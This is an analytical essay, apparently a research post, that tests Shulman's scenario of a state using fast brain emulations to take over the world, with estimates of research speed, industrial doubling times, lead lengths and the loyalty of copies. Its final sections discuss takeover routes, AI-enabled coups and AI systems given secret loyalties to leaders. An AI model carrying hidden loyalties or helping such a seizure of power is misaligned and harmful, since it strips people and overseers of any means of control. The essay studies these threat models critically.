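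In September, the AI company Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the formal version in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician had a five-year grant for the same job. That would make the agents about 166 times faster, though a grant's length is only a rough guide to how long the work would have taken.

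The agents wrote about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including 13 million lines of Lean. The finished proof uses about 29,500 smaller theorems. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and built on a large library of formal mathematics and on files from human projects. People occasionally suggested what to work on next but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem, according to the log in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

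The log also shows that the agents badly underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important step, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. On the fourth day, they rated another step as months of work, but they completed it within the 11 days. People planning research with fast workers might make the same mistake if they base their estimates on how long similar work has taken humans.

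The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform with a shared map of the theorems, which recorded how each one depended on others and helped the agents decide what to prove next. An agent could then work on one theorem without knowing how the others were being proved. A shared map is a practical way to reduce the parallelisation penalty, especially in mathematics, because a theorem's statement contains everything others need to use it.

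The other example, the classification of finite simple groups, is even larger. It is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to write a formal version, 43.1 million lines of Lean, in 24 days. This project had more human help than the Fermat proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and 715 papers and books that the project drew on.

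Both projects started from proofs humans had already found, so their durations show how fast the agents could translate and complete an argument, not how fast they could discover one. The mathematician with the grant told The Next Web that the Fermat result reveals nothing about mathematics itself. The classification project did require some new work. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record, and the project produced a new result in group theory. According to Anthropic, recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics, unlike the Fermat project.

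The agents worked this fast in large part because Lean could check their proofs without a human reading them. They could try many approaches, throw away the failures and build on the successes immediately. In the Fermat project, they proved about 115 theorems an hour on average.

### Work that somebody has to judge

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, even when it takes place entirely at a desk. Epoch AI tests AI systems on its own everyday work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the October round, the best two models met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong's November 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its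 employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings.

None of this is laboratory work, so slow experiments can't explain these results. The work required judging what was worth doing and whether it had been done well, and no program could check those judgements. So the speed of the mathematics projects is weak evidence about research in general, even research that consists only of thinking.

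The Epoch results are less of a problem for Shulman's scenario than for a similar scenario with today's AI. An accurate emulation of an Epoch researcher would meet Epoch's standard, because the researcher does. But if a thousand copies each wrote a research plan, someone would still have to judge the plans and choose one. Emulations could do this too, so it would take labour more than calendar time. If a plan's flaw showed up only in an experiment, finding it would take calendar time as well.

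Laboratory research has this difficulty too, along with the physical waiting that both mathematics projects avoided. Suppose the Fermat proof contained a chain of 100 theorems, each depending on the one before. The agents could get through such a chain in days because Lean checked each proof quickly. If each step had instead needed a one-day test on living cells, the chain would have taken at least 100 days, however many agents worked on it. If each step had needed a new batch of neurons that took a month to mature, the chain would have taken more than eight years.

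## How fast industry could copy itself

Fast research would give Shulman's state designs for new power stations, chip factories and robots, but the state would still have to build them. A robot arm doesn't move any faster when the emulation controlling it thinks a million times faster. To build much more than it can today, the state would need many more machines, and it would have to make them with the machines it already has.

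Growth like this compounds. If industry doubles in size every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t days.

| Doubling time | Growth in three days | Growth in a week | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.6% | 1.3% | 10 years |
| One month | 7% | 18% | 10 months |
| One week | 35% | 2 times the size | 10 weeks |
| One day | 8 times the size | 128 times the size | 10 days |

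Recent estimates for a fully automated economy with today's technology are close to the top row. After a week, such an economy would have about one new factory for every 75 it started with. Even if industry doubled every week, the state would have only a third more of it after three days.

### An economy with two industries

John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes the economy with two tables, one listing how much of each good every activity uses up and the other listing how much it produces. The economy's maximum growth rate is the highest at which the stocks of all the goods can keep growing together.

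Suppose there are only two goods, machines and steel, and nothing wears out. Each year, a machine in a workshop turns 10 tonnes of steel into two new machines, and a machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel. The economy starts with 100 machines in workshops, 100 in steelworks and 1,000 tonnes of steel. By the end of the year, the workshops have used up that steel to build 200 new machines, and the steelworks have made another 2,000 tonnes. The economy now has twice as much of both goods, so its doubling time is one year. It would run short of steel if it put a larger share of its machines in workshops, and would build fewer machines if it put a larger share in steelworks.

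Now suppose that every machine needs an operator and the country has only 200 operators. Once all 200 were busy, any new machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them. A real economy is in roughly this position, because it can make more machines but can't manufacture more workers.

The starting mix of machines also affects how fast industry can copy itself. If 180 of the 200 machines are in steelworks and can't do anything else, only the 20 in workshops can build new machines. The economy has plenty of steel, so it puts its new machines into workshops until the two industries are the same size.

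| | Machines, balanced start | Machines, too many steelworks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 |
| After 1 year | 400 | 240 |
| After 2 years | 800 | 360 |
| After 3 years | 1,600 | 720 |

The second economy takes two years to correct its mix, and only then starts to double every year.

### The same calculation for the United States

Binder (2026) did this calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do any job a person can do, including controlling robots, but that no other technology improves. An emulation that could learn would also be able to do all these jobs.

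On these assumptions, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included, compared with decades at present. According to Binder, output grows slowly now because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of their investment to replace worn-out equipment. They do this because there would be nobody to staff a second set of factories. Machine workers could staff those factories, which would make them worth building.

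Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the growth rate as each assumption becomes more realistic. The table converts these rates to doubling times. In the middle column, plants run day and night with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency. In the last column, they never stop.

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time, wartime hours | Doubling time, no stops |
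|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus consumption by people | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots hardly slow this economy's growth. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Industry as a whole can't double in six weeks, because a new robot also needs a factory, tools and a power supply. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, construction makes up about 20 per cent of output, machinery 17 per cent and robots only 1.4 per cent.

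Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. In the series, however, a tenfold rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 months at wartime hours.

For emulations, the cost could rise by far more than tenfold. Binder assumes that running one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. A server with eight chips would then replace about 130 people, at about $3,300 of computing equipment per job. The design in the 2026 memo on emulation uses 20,000 chips to run one emulation at five times human speed. Working without a break, that emulation would replace about 22 people, which comes to nearly $50 million per job at Binder's price per chip. A state might pay this for a brilliant engineer but not for a crane driver. Binder's calculation therefore applies to Shulman's scenario only if emulations become thousands of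 times cheaper to run, or if some simpler AI controls the robots.

The calculation is also conservative because it keeps production methods that companies designed around human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what would change if machine labour were cheap and speed mattered most. Companies wouldn't need offices. They would also buy cheaper machines that wore out sooner, since an economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wore out. Some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it uses less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder estimates that the doubling time with changes like these would be four to eight months, and doubts that any production methods people have used so far could make it much shorter.

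### The first doubling takes longer

Those figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Like the economy with too many steelworks, the US economy today has the wrong mix. It has too much housing and too many shops and services, and machinery makes up only 1.1 per cent of its output.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the fastest route from the present mix to the ideal one without lowering anyone's standard of living. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because both industries start small. Energy output takes about four years to double if plants keep their present hours, or 2.4 years at wartime hours, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about four. The next doubling takes about half as long as the first.

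The number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million by about the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants work wartime hours.

A determined government couldn't shorten the doubling time much by making people save more. Once about 70 per cent of output goes into investment, extra saving doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. So even if Shulman's state had perfect robot designs and complete control of the economy, with today's production methods it would still wait years for energy output to double for the first time.

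### Objections to yearly doubling

Critics of fast growth often point to construction delays, and the series gives a simple formula for their effect:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here g is the growth rate, a is what the growth rate would be without delays, and L is the time between making a machine and putting it to work. If industry would otherwise double in a year, a delay of a few months slows growth only modestly. Factories now usually take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish most factories in three to six months.

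Delays slow fast growth far more than slow growth. Suppose machines could make copies of themselves in a day, but each new machine took three months to start work. According to the formula, industry would double only about every three weeks. It can double in less time than the delay because a huge number of machines are always on the way. Binder's answer on construction delays is therefore convincing for yearly doublings, but the same delays would rule out doublings within days.

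Energy is also a problem for an economy that keeps its present fuels. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and replacing it with coal would be disastrous for the climate. Binder replies that switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth but not stop it. With either source, the economy would double in about a year and a half, assuming wartime hours and the costs forecast for 2030.

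Metals matter less. Copper ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is only about 0.5 per cent today, so miners have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. But metal mining is a tiny part of the economy, and the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only two or three per cent of its value over the first several doublings. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is extremely common. A commenter worried more about gold and silver, because extracting today's supply from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

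Another commenter expected advanced computer chips to be the main bottleneck, because their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that starting more factories early makes up for long construction times, but admitted not having investigated this in detail. But an industry can be small in money terms and still be very hard to expand. The objection about chips is stronger for emulations, because they need many more chips per worker than Binder assumes.

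The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a different problem, which they call "weak links". In their model, the tasks that people still do hold back output even after machines have taken over most of the others, so growth accelerates remarkably slowly. Binder replies that people could move to the remaining tasks. If machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, everyone could work on the last one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. By then, Binder expects, somebody would have automated that task too. His reply is reasonable if most people can learn the last task quickly. If it needs ten years of training, the shortage would begin much sooner.

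Governments might also forbid the robots. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not to stop it for long, because any country that allowed automated industry would soon be far richer than those that didn't. In Shulman's scenario the government runs the project, so its own regulators would be unlikely to block it.

Vasco Grilo, who shared a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on an online forum, commented that the analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair point, and a maximum growth rate is useful for Shulman's scenario mainly because it rules out faster growth. If the fastest possible economy doubles in a year, political will cannot make it double in a week without better technology.

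### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar figure with a much rougher method. They divide industrial growth into three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, then very small machines build things at the scale of atoms.

The first stage needs no new machines, so it could start soonest. Human workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would watch what they did and tell them how to do it better. Emulated experts could give the same advice, though the job wouldn't make use of their speed.

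Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual workers would roughly double output, and better-run firms would roughly triple it. The number of manual workers might also double, because office workers would lose their jobs to AI.

A tenfold increase in physical output looks too high. Binder's series uses figures for US manufacturing in which the best tenth of plants produce at least 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. It attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could fix, such as bad management. On those figures, an average plant would gain about 17 per cent, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect a threefold improvement. The two sources measure productivity differently, so their estimates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Ten times as much output would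 also need far more energy, and in Binder's model energy output can't double in the first two years.

In the second stage, robots and other machines make more robots, with no help from people. A group of factories makes the parts for machines that make other machines, so the group as a whole can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast this could happen by comparing the yearly output of factories with the value of the equipment needed to produce it and, separately, by calculating how long a robot would have to work to pay for its own production. They conclude that robots might double in number in about a year with today's physical technology.

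They are not sure of this figure. They call the work a rough research note, and their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, so a few years seems easy to believe and one year rather optimistic.

### How quickly doublings could get shorter

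Manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. If robots and the other machines they need become half as expensive to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so its doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other products that the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings. The figure for the US economy as a whole is about three. Computer chips have improved far faster, but they are an exception.

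Suppose industry starts with a doubling time of one year, which halves after every n doublings. The first n doublings take n years, the next n take half as long, and so on. After six halvings, the doubling time is a little under six days, and the total time so far is

n × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 1.97n years

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time (n) | Years until doublings take less than a week | Growth by then |
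|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 64 times |
| 3 | 5.9 | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 9.8 | 1.1 billion times |

The last column shows a serious problem for the slower cases. Davidson and Hadshar think the world's energy use could grow to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its current level. An economy that had to grow 260,000-fold before reaching weekly doublings would reach that limit first, unless it became far more energy-efficient.

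Counting robots instead of the whole economy leaves room for more doublings, because there are so few robots now. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion. That is a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings, which is what the bottom row of the table needs. The number of robots would then start doubling weekly just as it reached that limit.

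But a robot-maker can't learn much about mining or building power stations from its first million robots. Those industries are already enormous, so they have far fewer doublings of output left in which to improve. Davidson and Hadshar admit that one slow type of equipment could hold back all the others. Their fastest extrapolation ends with the number of robots doubling in less than a second, which suggests that the learning curves stop being meaningful well before that.

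All these times start from a fully automated economy. They leave out the years needed to correct the mix of industries, as well as construction delays, which matter more as doublings get shorter. Reaching weekly doublings in two years is therefore very optimistic, and two years is still about a hundred times longer than a week.

### Hanson's estimate

Hanson expects an economy of emulations to grow much faster than Binder does, doubling every few weeks to a month or so. He bases this on earlier changes in growth rather than on a study of factories. When people lived by hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming economies doubled about every thousand years, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen. The first change therefore sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and the second by about 65. Another change of that size would cut the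 doubling time from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months.

This method's weakness is that it has too few examples. In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson himself counts no more than three bursts of innovation in human history that substantially changed world economic growth. Two jumps in the growth rate aren't enough to predict the size of a third, and neither shows what would physically build a new factory in a month.

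Hanson's figure isn't absurd, though. It is roughly four to eight times faster than Binder's estimate for the best use of known production methods, so it would need better technology, but nothing close to impossible. In Davidson and Hadshar's middle case, with n at 3, industry would be doubling more than once a month after about five and a half years. Hanson also used a more conventional economic model in 2001, which Binder lists among the estimates that agree with a doubling time of about a year.

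Even the fastest of these figures is too slow for Shulman's "days". With a doubling time of three weeks, the state's industry would grow by about a quarter in its first week.

### Smaller and faster machines

Industry could copy itself faster if everything were smaller. In a comment on the third part of Binder's series, an engineer describes a cruder analysis of a machine shop that makes its own equipment. Most industrial processes take a fifth of the time if everything is a fifth of the size, although heating and electric motors don't follow this rule. With everything shrunk this way and a few other changes, the engineer got a doubling time of about five weeks. The small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones, but they could multiply first.

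Living things show that much shorter doubling times are possible. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar worry that bacteria are too simple to build anything complicated. So they prefer the example of fruit flies, which have brains and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions.

The speed at which fruit flies reproduce is weaker evidence for fast industrial copying than it seems. A fruit fly can make another fruit fly because it lives on fruit, which contains energy and materials that a plant spent weeks collecting. An industrial machine has to start from ore and sunlight, and it also has to make things that no living thing produces, such as computer chips and power lines.

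The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast an energy system could copy itself, given known physics and decades of engineering progress. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder designed a panel that only has to last one year. It would be a thin plastic film, much like the sheets farmers lay over soil, and robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground.

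With batteries and a power line 1,000 kilometres long, this system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Counting the energy and time needed to build the factories that make it, the system could double in about 16 days at best. The other designs that Binder considers could double in 9 to 23 days. Slow transport between factories could lengthen the doubling time to about a month.

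This limit covers only energy. Chips and robots have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might well be slower but finds them harder to analyse. An AI model also helped with the design, which relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Still, the result makes Hanson's month look possible for an advanced economy, and a few days look very difficult for any economy that has to store power overnight and send it over long distances.

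### What molecular manufacturing would change

Shulman mentioned automated molecular manufacturing, with a doubling time of well under a week. Davidson and Hadshar place it in their third stage, after robot factories, though they say AI might develop it sooner. The state would first need the research time to invent it.

Binder's energy limits would still apply to tiny machines. A tiny machine that uses stored power at night, or power from far away, needs the same batteries and cables as a large one, so its energy supply would still take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if the machines did everything where the sunlight fell. This is the most favourable case for Shulman, and its doubling time is close to the figure he used.

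Even self-copying machines that double in number every three days might not be fast enough. Suppose the state starts with a tonne of them and needs a billion tonnes. That takes 30 doublings, or about three months. To finish in nine days, which allows only three doublings, it would have to start with 125 million tonnes.

| Doubling time | Time from 1 tonne to a billion tonnes | Starting stock needed to finish in nine days |
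|---|---|---|
| Three days | 3 months | 125 million tonnes |
| One day | 1 month | 2 million tonnes |
| Six hours | 1 week | Less than 1 tonne |

A state that wants new infrastructure within days therefore needs either machines that double in hours or a large stock of machines built beforehand. If it needs only a few thousand tonnes, perhaps to make weapons or a small number of very advanced computers, slower machines or a smaller stock could be enough. One tonne of machines that doubles every three days would grow to about a thousand tonnes in a month.

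### Converting existing factories

"Infrastructure" could also mean something much less ambitious. The emulations might take over existing computers, robots and factories instead of building everything from raw materials.

How long this takes depends on how much has to change. Server farms need only new software, so they could start running emulations within hours. Emulations could take control of industrial robots, perhaps within days, if the robots already have suitable tools and connections. A car plant would need new tools, parts and suppliers to make something else.

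The Second World War gives some idea of how long manufacturers take to start making an unfamiliar product. In January 1942, General Motors formed an aircraft division to convert five of its East Coast plants, and in February the US government stopped the production of civilian cars. The first fighter from the converted plants flew at the end of August, about seven months after the division was formed. It was a Wildcat, which Grumman had already designed and was already producing. The carmaker Packard agreed in September 1940 to build Rolls-Royce's Merlin aircraft engine in Detroit, and its first engine ran about eleven months later, in August 1941.

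At a thousandfold speed-up, emulated engineers could have finished the drawings and production planning for either project within hours. They would still have had to wait for people or robots to move the old machines out, make new tools and test the first parts. It is hard to know how much of the seven months was planning, but if it was 90 per cent, the rest would still have taken three weeks.

Converting factories also doesn't create much new capacity. Binder modelled a US economy that could dismantle its existing equipment and buildings, worth about $50 trillion, and reuse the parts wherever they would help growth most. Even with an unrealistically high share of the parts recovered, energy output first doubled only a few months sooner. Most of what people have built is either already in use or, like housing, poorly suited to expanding industry.

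Longer working hours would help more quickly. Many factories run only one shift a day, five days a week, and the state could order them to run day and night. This would need more workers and materials, but no new buildings. In Binder's model, wartime hours bring the first doubling of energy output forward by almost two years, far more than dismantling does. A state with good plans and enough trained people could switch many factories to these hours within days, and output of some goods might rise sharply until parts ran short.

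## From more labour to control of the planet

A state with millions of extra researchers and factories running day and night would be very powerful, but other countries would still have their own governments and armies. In the last step of Shulman's scenario, the state takes control of all these countries. To do that, it has to stay ahead of rival projects, keep its emulations loyal, and turn their labour into power over other countries before those countries can stop it. Shulman and Hanson disagreed about nearly all of this, and the scenario doesn't cover what happens to other countries' nuclear weapons.

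### How long a lead could last

In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson argues that the biggest leads in history arose when nobody could copy the winner. Chimpanzees couldn't pick up improvements in the human brain, because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. People could copy their neighbours' farms and factories, so the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. He also lists forces that keep competitors close together, such as leaks, shared technical standards and dependence on each other's products. He expected all of these to affect emulation projects, which is partly why he thought a lead of much more than a year was unlikely.

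Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing Google and the investment firm Renaissance. He wrote that the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, but that it kept them better from the Nazis. If secrecy depends on whether the staff believe in the project, a project run by copies of a few loyal people should keep secrets unusually well.

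He also doubted that the leader would start selling emulations early, as Hanson expected. Mass copying would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance, so Shulman thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalise the project. He compared leaving it in private hands to letting citizens own nuclear missiles. Governments have already intervened over much less. Binder mentions that in 2026 the United States temporarily put export controls on an Anthropic model, days after its release, because it was so good at hacking.

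A lead of a few months is worth much more if the workers are fast. The table shows how much time each emulation would have to think before rivals caught up.

| Lead | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 month | 5 months | 82 years | 82,000 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

So Hanson could be right about the year and still wrong about how much it matters. At a fivefold speed-up, a year's lead is useful but not overwhelming. At a thousandfold speed-up, each researcher would have time for two careers in a month, though they might spend much of that time waiting for experiments.

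Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which molecular manufacturing already exists and one country gets emulated researchers a day before anyone else. They start at ten thousand times human speed. After an hour, or about a year of their own time, they have upgraded themselves to a hundred thousand times human speed, and after another hour they reach a million. He used the case to show that races become less stable when one group can do all its own research and manufacturing, though he didn't expect this future. He added that the first emulations would give no special advantage if computers were still so slow that the emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed.

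Hanson asked whether the story required manufacturing to double in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that about a cubic metre of advanced computers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough, so the story didn't depend on production. With the chips and design in the 2026 memo on emulation, a megawatt would run about a fourteenth of one emulation. A one-day lead is therefore decisive only if the leader already has far better computers than today's.

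Rivals could also steal the technology. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. An emulation might be harder to steal. By the memo's figures, it fills about 3.5 million gigabytes, which would take over a month to copy at ten gigabits a second. The thief would also end up with a worker chosen for loyalty to somebody else. The ideas that make emulations cheaper are much easier to copy. For example, two sentences are enough to explain how an event-driven simulation reduces computation.

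A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once digital workers hold all the secrets, because no human would know enough to be a useful spy. The commenter was writing about AI systems, but Shulman's state could also exclude humans from the work. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or maybe only months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

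Hanson accepted that one group could gain a sudden advantage if the software came last. If computers were already cheap, the group that made the final breakthrough in modelling could gain enormous wealth. That order now seems more likely, so this exception may matter more than Hanson's main forecast.

### Research at cost price

The leader's advantage also depends on who is right in the dispute between Hanson and Shulman about the rent that emulations could earn if they weren't doing research. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and could earn $200,000 working for others. If the leader puts 1,000 of them to work on improving the software, it spends $20 million and gives up $180 million in profit, for a total cost of $200 million. A rival that hired 1,000 human engineers at $200,000 each would pay the same. By Hanson's reasoning, the leader is richer but has no special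 advantage in research.

Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage snowballs. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself at cost were so useful, companies would form large cooperatives and sell to each other at cost. In practice, he wrote, breaking up conglomerates usually makes them more efficient.

Hanson's argument works well for 1,000 engineers but badly for ten million. If the leader rented out ten million, their wages would fall from $200,000 a year towards the $20,000 it costs to run each one, so the leader would give up little by keeping most of them for research. A rival couldn't hire ten million human engineers at any price, because there wouldn't be enough of them.

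The economist James Miller pointed out that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader wouldn't have an advantage in raising money. Shulman answered that lenders would have to trust the courts to make the borrower repay, which would be hard if the borrower had become more powerful than the courts. Even with unlimited credit, the rival would still be short of engineers.

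This advantage lasts only while no one else has a cheap design. Once a second project rents out emulations at close to cost, anyone with money can have millions of researchers, and Hanson's argument applies again. The dispute therefore depends largely on how quickly the design leaks.

### Keeping the copies loyal

In Shulman's scenario, a government scans people it trusts, tests their copies and repeatedly resets them to saved versions. In a 2010 paper, Shulman develops this into the idea of a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Copies of one saved version could staff a whole army, civil service and police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents.

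Somebody might plausibly agree to this. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one somewhere else. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An emulation who believed that the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting last night. A soldier willing to die for a country once might also be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies could carry on.

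Hanson's first reply was "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Two copies with the same values can still quarrel if each wants the same thing for itself, and the state needs people who put its orders above their own lives. A commenter on Hanson's later post *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that a million emulations who all believe that the individual comes first share a value but won't make a superorganism.

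It might need only a few of them, though. Hanson assumed that projects would choose people for their sanity and high wages, and such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. A government could search a whole country for one loyal expert and then make a million copies.

But copies also share the original's faults. Suppose that, even after testing, any given person has a 1 per cent chance of being secretly disloyal. An army with 1,000 unrelated officers would have about ten traitors, and the other 990 could stop them. If the officers were all copies of one person, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 were traitors. Scanning several people would make a total betrayal less likely, but would also bring back the risk of factions.

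*Shulman On Superorgs* also questions whether shared values are worth the drawbacks. Hanson notes that the parts of a single brain share values more closely than members of a species do, and that a team or company is more united than a nation. If sharing values on a large scale were easy and useful, we might expect to see more of it. He adds that evolution has already made people quite good at loyal teamwork, so pushing them further could make them worse at other things, such as thinking flexibly. Contracts and property rights might provide most of the same cooperation with fewer drawbacks. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its life, including when it ends, before anyone started the copy.

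This is a good argument against the idea that competition would produce one worldwide superorganism. It is weaker against Shulman's state, which doesn't need the most efficient possible workforce. If that state is far enough ahead, it can accept slightly less capable researchers as long as they are loyal.

Resetting workers creates a harder problem. Returning a copy to an old snapshot every few weeks keeps it from drifting far from the state's values, but also keeps it from becoming an expert. If the state saved new snapshots as workers learned, it would end up with thousands of different specialists whom it couldn't easily merge. Hanson notes that if it kept only one version, the copy that was best on average might be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job.

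Each new saved version of a specialist also needs new loyalty tests. If a specialist worked for a subjective year and then spent a month in tests, testing would take only 8 per cent of the time. But if disloyalty took ten years to appear, every year of learning would require ten years of testing. The state could keep the specialists working while it tested other copies of them. At a thousandfold speed-up, ten subjective years of testing would take only 3.7 days, but the state might be trying to take over the planet during those days.

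Shulman argued that Hanson's peaceful economy would need obedient emulations too. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice on Google's servers. When a new programming language makes them obsolete, Google plans to replace them with copies of Bob, and the Alices will die. Shulman wrote that if owners could make whole families of copies accept this repeatedly, a government could control its copies well enough to create a singleton.

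Hanson answered that people in poor societies have often accepted early death, and most of those societies weren't totalitarian. Owners could also promise obsolete workers a cheap retirement at slow speed, or replace them gradually so that they never had a reason to revolt together. Shulman asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could take over the world. Hanson didn't give a number, and asked Shulman for a model of how it would happen. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

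Hanson was right that accepting an eviction is very different from helping to conquer the world. But Shulman asked about a government that chooses its own emulations, so the fact that most emulations in a market wouldn't obey such a government doesn't answer his question.

### Loyal to whom?

"The state" may not remain a single actor for long, either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders have always needed many people to help them seize power, and that AI systems loyal only to them would remove this need. The leaders of an AI project could also give its systems secret loyalties. A post about the report, also called *AI-enabled coups*, says that similar dynamics could let somebody take over the world.

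The argument applies at least as well to emulations. Whoever picks the people to scan, perhaps a minister, a general or the project's director, decides who will run the army. An official might choose a close friend. Or the scanned people might decide to rule for themselves. The arrangements that protect Shulman's state from a human rebellion also leave humans with no way to remove whoever commands the emulations.

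Binder adds that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil can more easily ignore its people, and Binder worries that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

### Outgrowing everyone else

Binder estimates that industry in a fully automated economy would double once a year. At that rate, if the copies stay loyal, a state with a two-year head start would produce four times as much, including weapons, as an otherwise equal rival. In general, the leader's output would be 2^(lead/doubling time) times the rival's.

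| Lead | Industry doubles every year | Industry doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times the rival's output | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | about 4,100 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | limited by energy and materials |

These figures assume that the rival's industry doesn't grow until the lead ends. If it then starts doubling at the same rate, the ratio stays constant. With yearly doublings, a lead of a few months makes very little difference.

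Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating and larger economies grew faster. It uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is the same for every country. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of the world's output and the others together have 40 per cent. Choose k so that the larger economy would reach infinity after ten years, which means that the smaller one would take fifteen. After nine years, the larger economy is ten times its original size and the smaller one only two and a half times, so the leader's share has grown from 60 to 86 per cent. Just over ten months later, it is 98 per cent.

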